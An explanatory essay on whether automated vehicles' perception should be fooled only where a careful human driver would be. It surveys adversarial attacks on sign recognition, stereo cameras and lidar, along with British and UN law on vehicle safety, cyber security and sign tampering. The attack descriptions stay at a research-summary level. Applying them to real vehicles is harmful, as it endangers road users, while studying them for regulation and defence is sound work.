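# The careful human driver as a standard for how easily automated vehicles may be fooled

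## Background: perception, deception and the careful driver

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for some or all of a journey. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a person monitoring it. The part of the system called perception uses sensor data to work out where the road runs, what the signs require and who else is nearby. Perception makes mistakes, and since 2013 researchers have had an effective method for deliberately causing such mistakes in neural networks.

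Any automated vehicle can be fooled by something, as can any human driver, so regulators and manufacturers need a way to decide which failures to tolerate. One proposal, the human-equivalence standard, would allow a vehicle's perception to fail only where a careful and competent human driver's would fail too. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from British road law, where it means a higher standard of driving than the average driver's. Britain and the United Nations now use it to set the overall safety level of automated vehicles.

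### From sensors to labels

Most automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor to compensate for one another's weaknesses. Cameras record colour and detail, so they are the main source for signs, traffic lights and lane markings, but low light and bad weather degrade their images. Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works in the dark, but heavy rain, fog or snow can weaken it. Radar uses radio waves to measure speed and distance and works in nearly all weather, but its resolution is coarser. Manufacturers combine these sensors differently. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for the latest system from the robotaxi company Waymo.

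The sensor data go to a neural network, a program trained on a large number of labelled examples. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal settings until its answers match the labels. Given a camera frame, a typical detector returns a list in which each entry has a box around part of the image, a label such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A planning module uses the list to predict how other road users will move and to choose a path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it. A wrong label can therefore lead to a braking error.

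Vehicles with several sensors also have to merge the data, a step known as fusion. In early fusion, the software joins the raw data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, it runs a separate detector for each sensor and then compares the resulting lists of objects, which makes it easier to check one sensor against another. Extra sensors help, but an attacker can still target the fusion step itself, as Khan and colleagues point out.

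### Disturbance and attack

A network's output depends on every pixel it receives. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate how to nudge each pixel so that the score for the right label falls and another label's score rises. Repeating this step many times will often flip the label, even if the total change is kept small. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this an evasion attack. An attacker without a copy can submit test images and study the outputs, or work out the alteration on a different network, because an image that fools one network often fools another. Each method produces an adversarial input, which someone has deliberately altered so that a machine misreads it.

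An attack is defined partly by intent. Rain on the lens, low sun and worn paint also change the sensor data, but nobody arranged them. Gupta and Passerone class weather and lighting as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, not as attacks. The physical effect may be the same. In one experiment they describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software classified it as 80. The same patch of light reflected from a shop window would be an accident. Some errors need no disturbance. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon*, a short notice from the University of Central Florida, adds billboards and Burger King signs to the innocent causes.

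The human-equivalence standard covers both accidental and deliberate deception because it depends on how a careful driver would interpret the scene, not on what caused it. Attacks get most of the attention because an attacker can search for a weakness that weather might expose only once in years.

Where the alteration takes place also matters. In the best-known laboratory example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change to the image data. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that this change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Such an attack alters data inside a computer. A physical attack uses objects, paint or light, and has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through a real camera. Its marks are therefore often visible, like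 the black and white stickers that one group put on road signs in an early demonstration. Some physical attacks require no knowledge of the network. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to confuse a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views. On one commercial model, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

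A change that nobody can see would almost certainly not fool a careful human driver. It is harder to know whether a driver who notices a visible sticker on a sign would still read the sign correctly at speed.

### The standard as a condition

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, gave the idea a precise form for machine vision in general. Adapted to driving, it needs only a little notation. Let x be the original scene and x′ the altered one, let D be the careful driver's judgement of a scene, and let M be the machine's output. The condition is then:

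**If D(x′) = D(x), then M(x′) = M(x).**

If an alteration does not change the driver's judgement, it must not change the machine's output. The condition does not apply to alterations that do change the driver's judgement.

The condition above differs from Hu and colleagues' requirement in two ways. They took their human judgements from online participants, not from people selected as careful drivers. Their requirement also compares a network's average results over many images, changed by amounts that do not measurably worsen people's answers, so a single misread sign would breach the condition above but might not breach theirs.

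The condition is a no-change version of the standard, which tests whether the network's labels stay the same, not whether they are correct. Hu and colleagues also set out a correct-judgement version, under which the network's accuracy must not fall. Only the correct-judgement version requires the right answer for every test image. The two versions can give opposite verdicts, as they do in Hu and colleagues' small worked example. A standard image classifier labelled one of three photographs correctly, and two of six brightened copies. It passed the correct-judgement version because its accuracy was one third before and after. It failed the no-change version because one of the six copies received a different label from the original photograph, so only 83% of labels were preserved. The required figure was 100%, because the three mildest changes had altered no labels.

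A machine can also miss a change that a careful driver would notice. Suppose a highway authority lowers a limit and repaints a 30 sign as 20. The driver now reads 20, but the machine still reports 30. The machine has misread the sign without breaching the no-change version, because the driver's judgement did change. This is a known weakness of neural networks. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that the networks were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and not sensitive enough to relevant ones. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered images of handwritten digits until people saw a different number but the classifier did not. Networks trained to withstand small alterations were more vulnerable to this than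 undefended ones, which is a greater problem for the no-change version. Reading digits is very different from driving in traffic, but a manufacturer who trained only for constancy would be taking a real risk.

The two versions agree where driver and machine both read the original correctly and the driver still reads the altered scene correctly. Research on attacks usually starts from such cases. For example, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts an altered image as adversarial only if the machine labelled the original correctly, people's most common label stays the same, and the machine's label now differs from theirs. It also requires that people rate the image as hardly more tampered-with than an untouched one. The human-equivalence standard does not require this, so a driver may notice the tampering as long as they still read the sign as 30.

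### One sign, four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, someone tampers with a 30 km/h sign overnight, but the legal limit stays at 30 km/h. The next morning, a careful driver and an automated vehicle both drive past the sign.

| | Machine still reads 30 | Machine now reads 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver still reads 30** | A sticker on the rim misleads neither. No breach. | Strips of tape across the 3 mislead only the machine. **Breach.** |
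| **Driver now reads 80** | Thin paint closes the 3 into an 8 for the eye, but the camera picks up the old numeral. No breach. | A well-made false plate covers the whole face and misleads both. No breach. |

The vehicle falls short of the standard only with the tape, and it does better than required with the thin paint. The false plate is uncomfortable because the vehicle may drive past a school at 80 while its perception still meets the standard. Subtler changes than a crude forgery can also mislead both people and machines. When Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for about a fifteenth of a second, alterations designed to mislead machines also influenced the people's answers.

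People may disagree about whether an altered road sign would also fool a human driver. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that an altered 35 mph sign caused a 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera to read the limit as 85. A Mobileye spokesperson suggested that the sign would fool a human too, according to Mind Matters' *McAfee* (2020). Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* said that everyone still reads it as 35. Only evidence on how drivers read that sign could settle the disagreement.

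Both articles also argue that even a driver who misread the numeral would look at the street and doubt that 85 could be the limit, which bears on the word "judgement". A convincing false plate fools the driver if D stands for the number on the sign. But if D stands for the speed limit that actually applies, a careful driver on a busy shopping street may not be fooled, and a machine that accepts the plate is in breach. Anyone who uses the standard has to choose between these readings, and the second is much more demanding.

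Signs are the simple case, because the sign is there and the only issue is its label. A detector can also miss an object or report one that does not exist. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could use any input whose meaning was unambiguous. Its example of a catastrophic error was a car's vision system confidently finding no person ahead when there was one. Khan and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which attackers feed false signals to a lidar so that the vehicle registers a "phantom" obstacle.

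The condition covers both if D and M represent everything on the road ahead rather than a single label. The machine must keep reporting a pedestrian whom the driver still sees, and must keep reporting a lane as empty if the driver still judges it empty. The condition also covers a picture of a pedestrian on a hoarding. The driver judges it to be a picture, so a machine that starts to report a person there violates the condition. Missing a pedestrian is likely to cause a collision, while reporting one who is not there is likely to cause needless hard braking, but the standard as stated gives the two errors equal weight.

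### Equivalence in perception and equivalence in safety

Meeting the standard would not make a vehicle safe, because the vehicle could still respond badly to what it perceived correctly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a Waymo robotaxi that stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm, near children who were getting off. The stop suggests that the robotaxi had detected the bus, in which case the fault lay in what it did next. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports sets of perception errors that scored well on the usual measures of perception and still made a simulated car break driving rules. This is only indirect evidence here, because those measures are not a careful driver's judgement.

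Conversely, an automated vehicle could fall short in perception and still be safer overall. It does not drink or get tired, and if doctored signs are rare enough, misreading every one of them would hardly affect its crash rate.

Waymo's collisions with gates and chains show how much a count of injuries can differ from a comparison with a careful driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of unexpected driving. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent to Waymo the next month, the regulator wrote that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", and that it knew of no alleged injuries. Waymo later counted 16 collisions with chains, gates and other barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injury (Carrier Management, 2025). The company recalled 1,212 vehicles to correct the software (NHTSA,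 2025), and the regulator closed the case in July 2025 (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). It is unclear from the recall notice whether the software failed to detect the barriers or detected them and failed to stop. If perception was at fault, a careful driver would not have shared these failures, and a count of injuries would have missed all 16.

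### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of the human-equivalence standard think the careful driver is the right bar for perception. Some critics think the bar is too low because it allows a machine any error that a person would also make, including errors that better sensors could prevent. Others say that it is too high for any system engineers can currently build, or that it is the wrong kind of bar because harm matters on the road, not resemblance to a human observer.

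This dispute is partly about values, but much of it depends on evidence. The standard demands little beyond what a vehicle would do anyway if the same alterations mostly fool both people and machines, but a great deal if they don't. Attacks that no driver could see raise a separate problem. They don't affect a driver's judgement, so a vehicle fooled by one always breaches the standard, yet it is not obvious why a human should set the standard for a signal that no human can perceive. Regulators also cannot enforce the standard until someone turns a careful driver's judgement into a test that a vehicle can pass or fail.

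## What the law requires and what it leaves out

British criminal courts judge people's driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Under section 2A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. Under section 3ZA, driving is careless if it simply falls below the standard.

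Both sections also settle what this imaginary driver knows: whatever a driver in that position ought to have noticed, plus anything the accused actually knew. Suppose prosecutors charge a motorist with careless driving because he believed a forged speed limit plate. If a competent and careful driver would have believed it too, he has a good defence. If he lives on the street and knew the real limit, his defence is much weaker. (Speeding is a separate offence with its own rules.)

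The human-equivalence standard resembles the criminal test in comparing a vehicle's reading of a single scene with a careful driver's, but it lacks the rule about actual knowledge. Under the criminal test, if a vehicle's stored map gave the real speed limit, that information would count against it, even though a visiting motorist would not have it. When Parliament legislated for automated vehicles, it kept the careful driver as the benchmark but compared the overall safety of many vehicles instead of one person's driving on one occasion.

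### Why ministers set the level

The change began with a four-year review by two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. They consulted on three possible standards, under which an automated vehicle would have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault; or
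- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

The options would treat a deceived vehicle differently. Under the second, much would depend on whether being fooled by a forged sign counts as fault. Under the third, the cause of a collision would hardly matter, because only the total counts.

Every respondent wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Only five backed the second option. Others proposed a fixed improvement on human driving, of between 5% and 75%, and some thought all three options were too low.

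In their joint report of January 2022, the Law Commissions left the choice of safety standard to ministers, who answer to voters. No standard removes all risk, so setting one means deciding which remaining risks the public should accept. The Commissions considered this a political question, and the Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish advocates, had called it "quintessentially a policy decision". The Commissions therefore recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a measurable standard that includes a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

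The Commissions expected this standard to be most useful after vehicles were on the road. Crashes are too rare to show in advance whether a vehicle meets it. The Commissions' report cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that automated vehicles would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a death rate 20% below the US average. Before deployment, officials would have to examine the manufacturer's evidence for a wide range of scenarios and decide whether any known but rare risks were acceptable. The Commissions gave the example of an aircraft landing on a motorway. A sign altered to mislead cameras is another such risk, and the officials' decision about it would not have to depend on whether a human driver would cope.

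The government of the day then proposed to hold self-driving vehicles to the standard it expected of human drivers, "competent and careful". Of those who responded to the consultation, 56% supported the proposal and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Many asked what the phrase meant when applied to a machine.

### The duty in the 2024 Act

Section 2 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must be "framed with a view to securing" that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer.

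This duty falls on the minister who drafts the principles, so a manufacturer does not breach section 2 when its vehicle misreads a sign. The words "with a view to securing" describe an aim, so the minister has to direct the principles at the two results but need not guarantee them. The section also compares vehicles in general with drivers in general, which allows a vehicle to do worse than people at one task and better at others.

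The principles affect a particular vehicle when its developer applies for authorisation. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can drive itself "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it and ready to step in. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The assessment depends on where and in what circumstances the vehicle will travel, so it could pass for motorways and fail for a city where vandals can reach many of the signs.

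The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement when assessing safety. This gives the principles considerable weight but does not make them binding. The Law Commissions, which had proposed a similar duty for regulators, noted that an authority may depart from statutory guidance only for cogent and compelling reasons.

Two later sections deal with vehicles already in use. Section 38 requires an annual assessment of the whole fleet's performance, including how far it is consistent with the principles. Under section 8, the Secretary of State may vary, suspend or withdraw an individual authorisation if the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, whatever the cause. If a misread sign led to an infraction, the minister could act without first establishing whether a careful driver would have misread it too, although that would surely be relevant to the decision.

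Little of this applies yet. As of June 2026, the official text still marked sections 1, 2 and 8 as prospective. Under section 2, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first statement.

### The draft principles

On 17 June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft statement that sets the level of safety as "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers. The Act also permits a higher level. The department thought equivalence would balance safety against delay, but a number of respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found that level too low.

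That call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. Most respondents listed things a careful and competent driver does, such as anticipating hazards, obeying signs and allowing for the weather. Members of the public who attended workshops for the department did the same, and often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The department therefore wrote the principles as behaviours. None of the ten principles mentions deception, but deception could affect how well a vehicle meets any of the first nine.

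| | Draft principle, in brief | How deception might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | The vehicle misreads an altered speed limit sign. |
| 2 | Keep control of the vehicle | It swerves or brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. |
| 3 | Predict, detect and respond to hazards | It misses a pedestrian or a stationary car. |
| 4 | Adapt to road and weather conditions | It takes a reflection on a wet road for a lane marking. |
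| 5 | Behave predictably | It stops without a reason that other drivers can see. |
| 6 | Improve road safety for everyone | Its errors fall mainly on one group, such as motorcyclists. |
| 7 | Interact safely with all road users | It takes a cyclist for part of the background. |
| 8 | Interact safely with emergency services | It obeys an impostor or ignores a real police officer. |
| 9 | Operate only within its design limits | It does not recognise that its view of the road has become unreliable. |
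| 10 | Suit the territory where it will operate | This principle mainly restricts which human data count in a comparison. |

Principle 3 comes closest to a rule about perception. It requires vehicles to detect existing and potential hazards and to take safe, timely action suited to the context. But it treats detection and response together, so a vehicle that is slow to recognise an object might still comply by leaving a wide margin. It also does not specify how many hazards a vehicle may miss, or whether a miss is more excusable if a human would have missed it too.

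Principle 9 would help if the vehicle detected a problem, such as a dirty camera, because it could then slow down or stop. But a successful attack often makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a vehicle can't easily respond to a problem it hasn't detected.

Principle 10 would limit the human data that could be used to apply the human-equivalence standard. If a safety assessment compares a vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in Great Britain. Most laboratory evidence on what fools people, including the online judgements that Hu and colleagues collected, would be unlikely to qualify. A developer who wanted to show that a careful British driver would also misread a certain sign would probably have to run a new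 study.

The department left cyber resilience and explainability (the ability to account for a vehicle's decisions) out of the principles. It thought other parts of the regulatory system would deal better with both. For cyber security, it referred readers to a separate call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*.

This division of work is reasonable, but deliberate deception of a camera does not fit neatly on either side. If low sun makes a 30 sign look like 80, principles 1 and 4 apply. If someone uses a mirror to produce the same patch of light, principle 1 still applies because the vehicle has misread a sign, but security specialists would expect to deal with the case because it is an attack.

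The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from an industry body for transport technology, supports the draft but argues that it needs clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. For perception, that would mean deciding what counts as detecting a hazard, how early the vehicle must detect one and how often it may fail.

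### The UN regulations

Britain prefers to align its standard with the international one. The UN has two parallel texts on automated driving systems because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority in one country tests and approves a type of vehicle and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

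The central clause of No. 185, as quoted by the Department for Transport, requires that "as a general concept" the system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft global technical regulation made the same comparison and also required the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk. Manufacturers seeking approval must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026).

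A vehicle that can be deceived may meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Suppose a cheap forged sign fools both careful drivers and automated vehicles, but a simple check against a stored map would expose it. A vehicle without the check does no worse than a careful driver, but an approval authority could still find the risk unreasonable because the manufacturer knew about it and could easily have removed it.

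Reports differ on when No. 185 takes effect. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it in June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected it to enter into force in about a month. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the responsible UN working party gave January 2027. The treaty notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) supports the later date. It still labels the text a draft and puts the number 185 in square brackets. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months after the notice, about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A country that objects, or that gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it then.

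Approval under No. 185 will involve few fixed tests. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the two texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, and less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to meeting reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whether an approval authority sees results for altered signs will therefore depend largely on which risks the manufacturer includes in its argument and how closely the authority questions it about the rest. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of inconsistencies in No. 185, including requirements for which the text has no specific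 assessment.

Separate guidance will explain how to apply the competent and careful driver standard. The United Kingdom made the first proposal for this guidance on 31 May 2026, and experts discussed a revised version in Brussels in July. The revision, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the driver a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Each manufacturer would explain how it had determined and applied the concept, taking account of national differences. It could use a reference driver model, as UN Regulation No. 157 does for automated lane keeping, compare behaviours, or combine approaches. No approach would be preferred over the others. Any data about human drivers would have to be appropriately selected, processed and interpreted.

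"Technology-neutral" presumably means that the comparison should favour neither cameras nor lidar, and should not require a machine to see as a person does. This wording makes it hard, though not impossible, to read the clause as an error-by-error comparison with human eyesight. A manufacturer could adopt the human-equivalence standard for perception and defend it as part of its own approach, while a competitor could use crash statistics or simulated near misses. The guidance is not final, and the UN timetable sets adoption for March 2027.

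Newer designs may make a rule about perception harder to write. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to deciding how to drive. Such a model does not have to produce a list of labelled objects that an assessor could compare with a driver's description of the scene. Assessors could still compare the model's driving with a human's, which is already the main comparison in the UN texts.

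In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept them for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, ranging from work zones to remote assistance, and none is about cyber security or the deception of sensors.

### From a level of safety to a rule about deception

Neither the Act's safety test nor the draft British principles contain a rule that a vehicle may be fooled only by what would also fool a careful driver. The UN clause on the competent and careful driver also concerns a level of safety. The human-equivalence standard is therefore a contestable inference from that level.

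A supporter might argue that because the law requires an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful driver, its perception must not fail where the driver's would succeed. A careful driver can read a 30 sign with tape across it, so a vehicle that reads 80 is, on this view, less safe than that driver at that moment.

The argument is weak at the words "at that moment", because it works only if a vehicle has to match the driver in every situation, whereas section 2 of the Act compares levels of safety across vehicles and drivers. The draft principles support the argument better, because an assessor can check behaviours one at a time. But the department treats good behaviour as evidence that automated vehicles "collectively" will be equivalent to careful drivers, and a vehicle could show every required behaviour on a test route without encountering an altered sign.

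These laws can also be stricter than the human-equivalence standard. A vehicle that follows a convincing forgery meets that standard, but it might still fail the UN condition on unreasonable risk or commit a traffic infraction that leads a British minister to review its authorisation.

### Cyber security rules

The law deals with deliberate deception mostly through cyber security and criminal law. UN Regulation No. 155, the main international text on vehicle cyber security, requires a manufacturer to run a cyber security management system. This is a set of procedures for finding and handling security risks from a vehicle's design until after its sale. An approval authority audits and certifies the system. For each new type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. It must also watch for attacks on vehicles in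 use and respond to them.

According to guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an authority should share its cyber security information with other authorities at least 14 days before it grants a first approval under No. 155, so that they can comment.

How far No. 155 covers tape on a road sign is less certain. The regulation defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. On a narrow reading, the tape threatens no component, because the camera works properly, nobody has entered the vehicle's network, and the software has processed a real image of a real object. On a broader reading, the attacker has used a weakness in the software to disrupt one of the vehicle's functions, as a hacker would. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a manufacturer that lists only attacks through cables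 and radio links would miss some of the cheapest attacks.

Even on that reading, No. 155 would not set a human-equivalence standard. It concerns how well the manufacturer identifies and manages risks, and does not compare the vehicle with a human driver. A manufacturer might reasonably put most of its effort into defending against a remote attack that could reach thousands of vehicles, and much less into defending against a sticker that affects one junction, even if a careful driver would be immune to both.

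The UN is still discussing how to coordinate safety and security. One proposal would require a single authority to certify a manufacturer's management systems for cyber security and automated driving, and to approve the vehicle type. Industry associations objected in September 2026 that this would lead to double or triple approvals. In October the Netherlands proposed a further management system specifically for AI, covering training data, model development, testing and monitoring in use. A weakness to altered signs can arise at any of those stages, so such a system might be a natural way to address it, but it too would regulate the manufacturer's procedures and set no limit on errors.

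### Offences against signs, sensors and vehicles

Criminal law deals with the person who carries out the attack. The Law Commissions' 2022 report found that existing offences already covered most conceivable interference with automated vehicles. Hacking into a vehicle's software falls under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. For physical attacks in England and Wales, the most important provision is section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988. It makes it an offence to intentionally put something on or over a road, or interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, including signs, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. There is an exception for lawful authority or reasonable cause.

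The Commissions thought section 22A would cover defacing signs or white lines, blocking a vehicle's sensor and confusing its lidar with a laser, as long as the danger was obvious. Section 22A does not apply in Scotland, but the common law offence of culpable and reckless conduct covers the same behaviour there.

The reasonable person in section 22A knows whatever the accused knew. This partly answers an attacker who argues that a few strips of tape are not obviously dangerous because any driver can still read the sign. Someone who copied a pattern from a research paper because it makes cameras read the sign as 80 could hardly rely on how harmless it looked to people. A teenager who put stickers on the same sign as a joke would have a better defence to this charge, although the stickers might still amount to criminal damage.

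Some consultees wanted a new offence of tampering with the infrastructure on which automated vehicles rely, and 86% of those who responded saw merit in the idea. The Commissions decided against it because existing offences already covered dangerous interference, as well as damage that caused no danger. Even water-soluble paint on a pavement has counted as criminal damage. A new offence would have added only trivial acts such as splashing mud on a sign, which the Commissions did not want to criminalise. But carefully placing mud to change how cameras read a sign could meet the existing danger test.

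The Law Commissions recommended two changes. It is already an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brakes or "other part of its mechanism", and they wanted the law to state that this includes sensors and software. They also recommended a more serious version of the section 22A offence for England and Wales, for interference that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused meant to interfere with the vehicle, the road or traffic equipment, but not that they intended or foresaw the harm. In consultation, 91% agreed with the more serious offence. One of the few objections was that it seemed unfair to punish tampering with an automated vehicle more severely than tampering with an ordinary one. The Commissions thought this objection had some merit and urged the government to consider extending the offence to conventional vehicles.

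A law written around human perception may not cover automated vehicles. The Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it a crime to shine a laser at a vehicle only if the beam dazzles or distracts a person with control of it, or is likely to. The Law Commissions pointed out that the offence would not apply to an automated vehicle with nobody in control. A laser could still blind the vehicle's cameras, but prosecutors would have to use section 22A or another offence.

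Punishing the attacker does not settle whether the vehicle should have withstood the attack, and in many cases the police may never find out who altered the sign. Injured people can be compensated without an answer to either question, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer directly liable to them when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Liability in an ordinary car accident depends on the driver's negligence, but a pedestrian hit by a deceived automated vehicle would not have to prove that a careful driver would have read the sign correctly. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the attacker or the manufacturer, and the comparison with a careful driver could matter in that dispute.

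## The case for the careful driver as the bar

No current law contains a rule about deception, so supporters of the human-equivalence standard have to defend it on its merits. They draw on machine learning research and writing about accident law, much of it by people who were not defending this standard.

### Roads built for human eyes

Highway authorities design signs, signals and lane markings for people to read, and a speed limit sign means only what it communicates to a driver. A supporter can therefore argue that a competent reader's judgement determines the right answer, and isn't just a convenient way to check the machine's. For example, a 30 sign with tape across the 3 still means 30 if every careful driver reads it that way.

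Security researchers' definitions also depend on human judgement. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by the limits on what they can present to the machine. The road examples below are hypothetical.

| Type of input | Limit on the attacker | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A person cannot tell the altered input from the original | A pattern on a sign, too faint to see |
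| Content-preserving change | The input must clearly still show the same thing | Tape on a 30 sign that drivers still read as 30 |
| Non-suspicious input | It must look genuine to a person | A plausible new sign in a place the attacker chooses |
| Content-constrained input | It must carry a certain kind of content | Any sign that people read as 30 |
| Unconstrained input | None | A bag over the sign |

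Human judgement sets the limit in the first three rows and usually in the fourth. The exception is malicious software, which must still work after the attacker disguises it. Anyone can test that by running the program, whereas someone has to read a road sign to find out what it means.

Gilmer and colleagues also explain why a mathematical measure is a poor substitute for a human viewer. Most of the defence research they reviewed limited the attacker to changes below a fixed total size, added up over the pixels. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change on that measure, though a person would hardly notice it. Two altered images can also measure equally far from the original even though one looks almost untouched and the other obviously damaged.

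Their discussion of stop signs is less helpful to supporters of the standard. An attacker who wants a crash doesn't need a subtle pattern, because knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works every time. A careful driver might miss a fallen sign too, in which case the vehicle would still meet the standard. Supporters can reply that a careful driver also notices the junction and the crossing traffic, but then the comparison has to cover the whole scene.

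The argument from meaning also applies only to things whose meaning people decide. A pedestrian is in the road whether or not anyone sees her, so a driver's judgement is only evidence of whether she is there.

### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

A regulator could instead publish a list of known attacks and require vehicles to resist each one, but the list would soon be out of date. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Attackers have the advantage because they act after the manufacturer. A manufacturer can train a network on examples of known attacks, but once it releases the software, an attacker can search the finished product for whatever the training missed.

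Because the human-equivalence standard does not depend on what caused an error, it would already cover a technique that someone invents next year.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, make a related criticism of safety engineering in general. Industry standards concentrate on reducing the risk from specific, identified hazards and assume that a human is supervising the vehicle. Without a supervisor, the vehicle itself has to deal with an open world. On this view, the human driver used to handle the hazards that engineers had not identified, and the careful-driver standard requires the vehicle to do so instead.

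A rule that covers every attack does not help testers find those attacks. Gilmer and colleagues note that calculating exactly how well a network resists even small pixel changes is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. A pass would therefore usually mean only that the testers found no failure, and one could still exist. A list of attacks would have the same weakness, and the manufacturer would not have to look beyond it.

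### Human vision as proof that it can be done

Supporters argue that the careful-driver standard addresses regulators' occasional worry that a strict rule will demand the impossible, because it never requires more information than the scene contains. A vehicle breaches the standard only where a careful driver would have judged the scene correctly, so the light reaching the driver's seat must have contained enough information to do so. A rule that a vehicle must never be fooled would require it to see through a perfect forgery.

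This proves that the task is possible, but not that engineers know how to build a machine that does it. People also use a great deal of background knowledge when they drive, which a network trained on labelled pictures may lack.

Another difficulty is that the careful driver is an ideal. Camouflage, smoke and odd lighting fool real people, and even good drivers sometimes miss a sign. Even if careful drivers can read each of a thousand altered signs, any one of them might still miss some.

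The law already accepts that a driving standard can be somewhat unfair to the people held to it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, although a learner can hardly be expected to reach it. The court was protecting the person the learner injured, and supporters of the careful-driver standard likewise want to protect people whom automated vehicles might injure.

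### Protection for the people a vehicle hits

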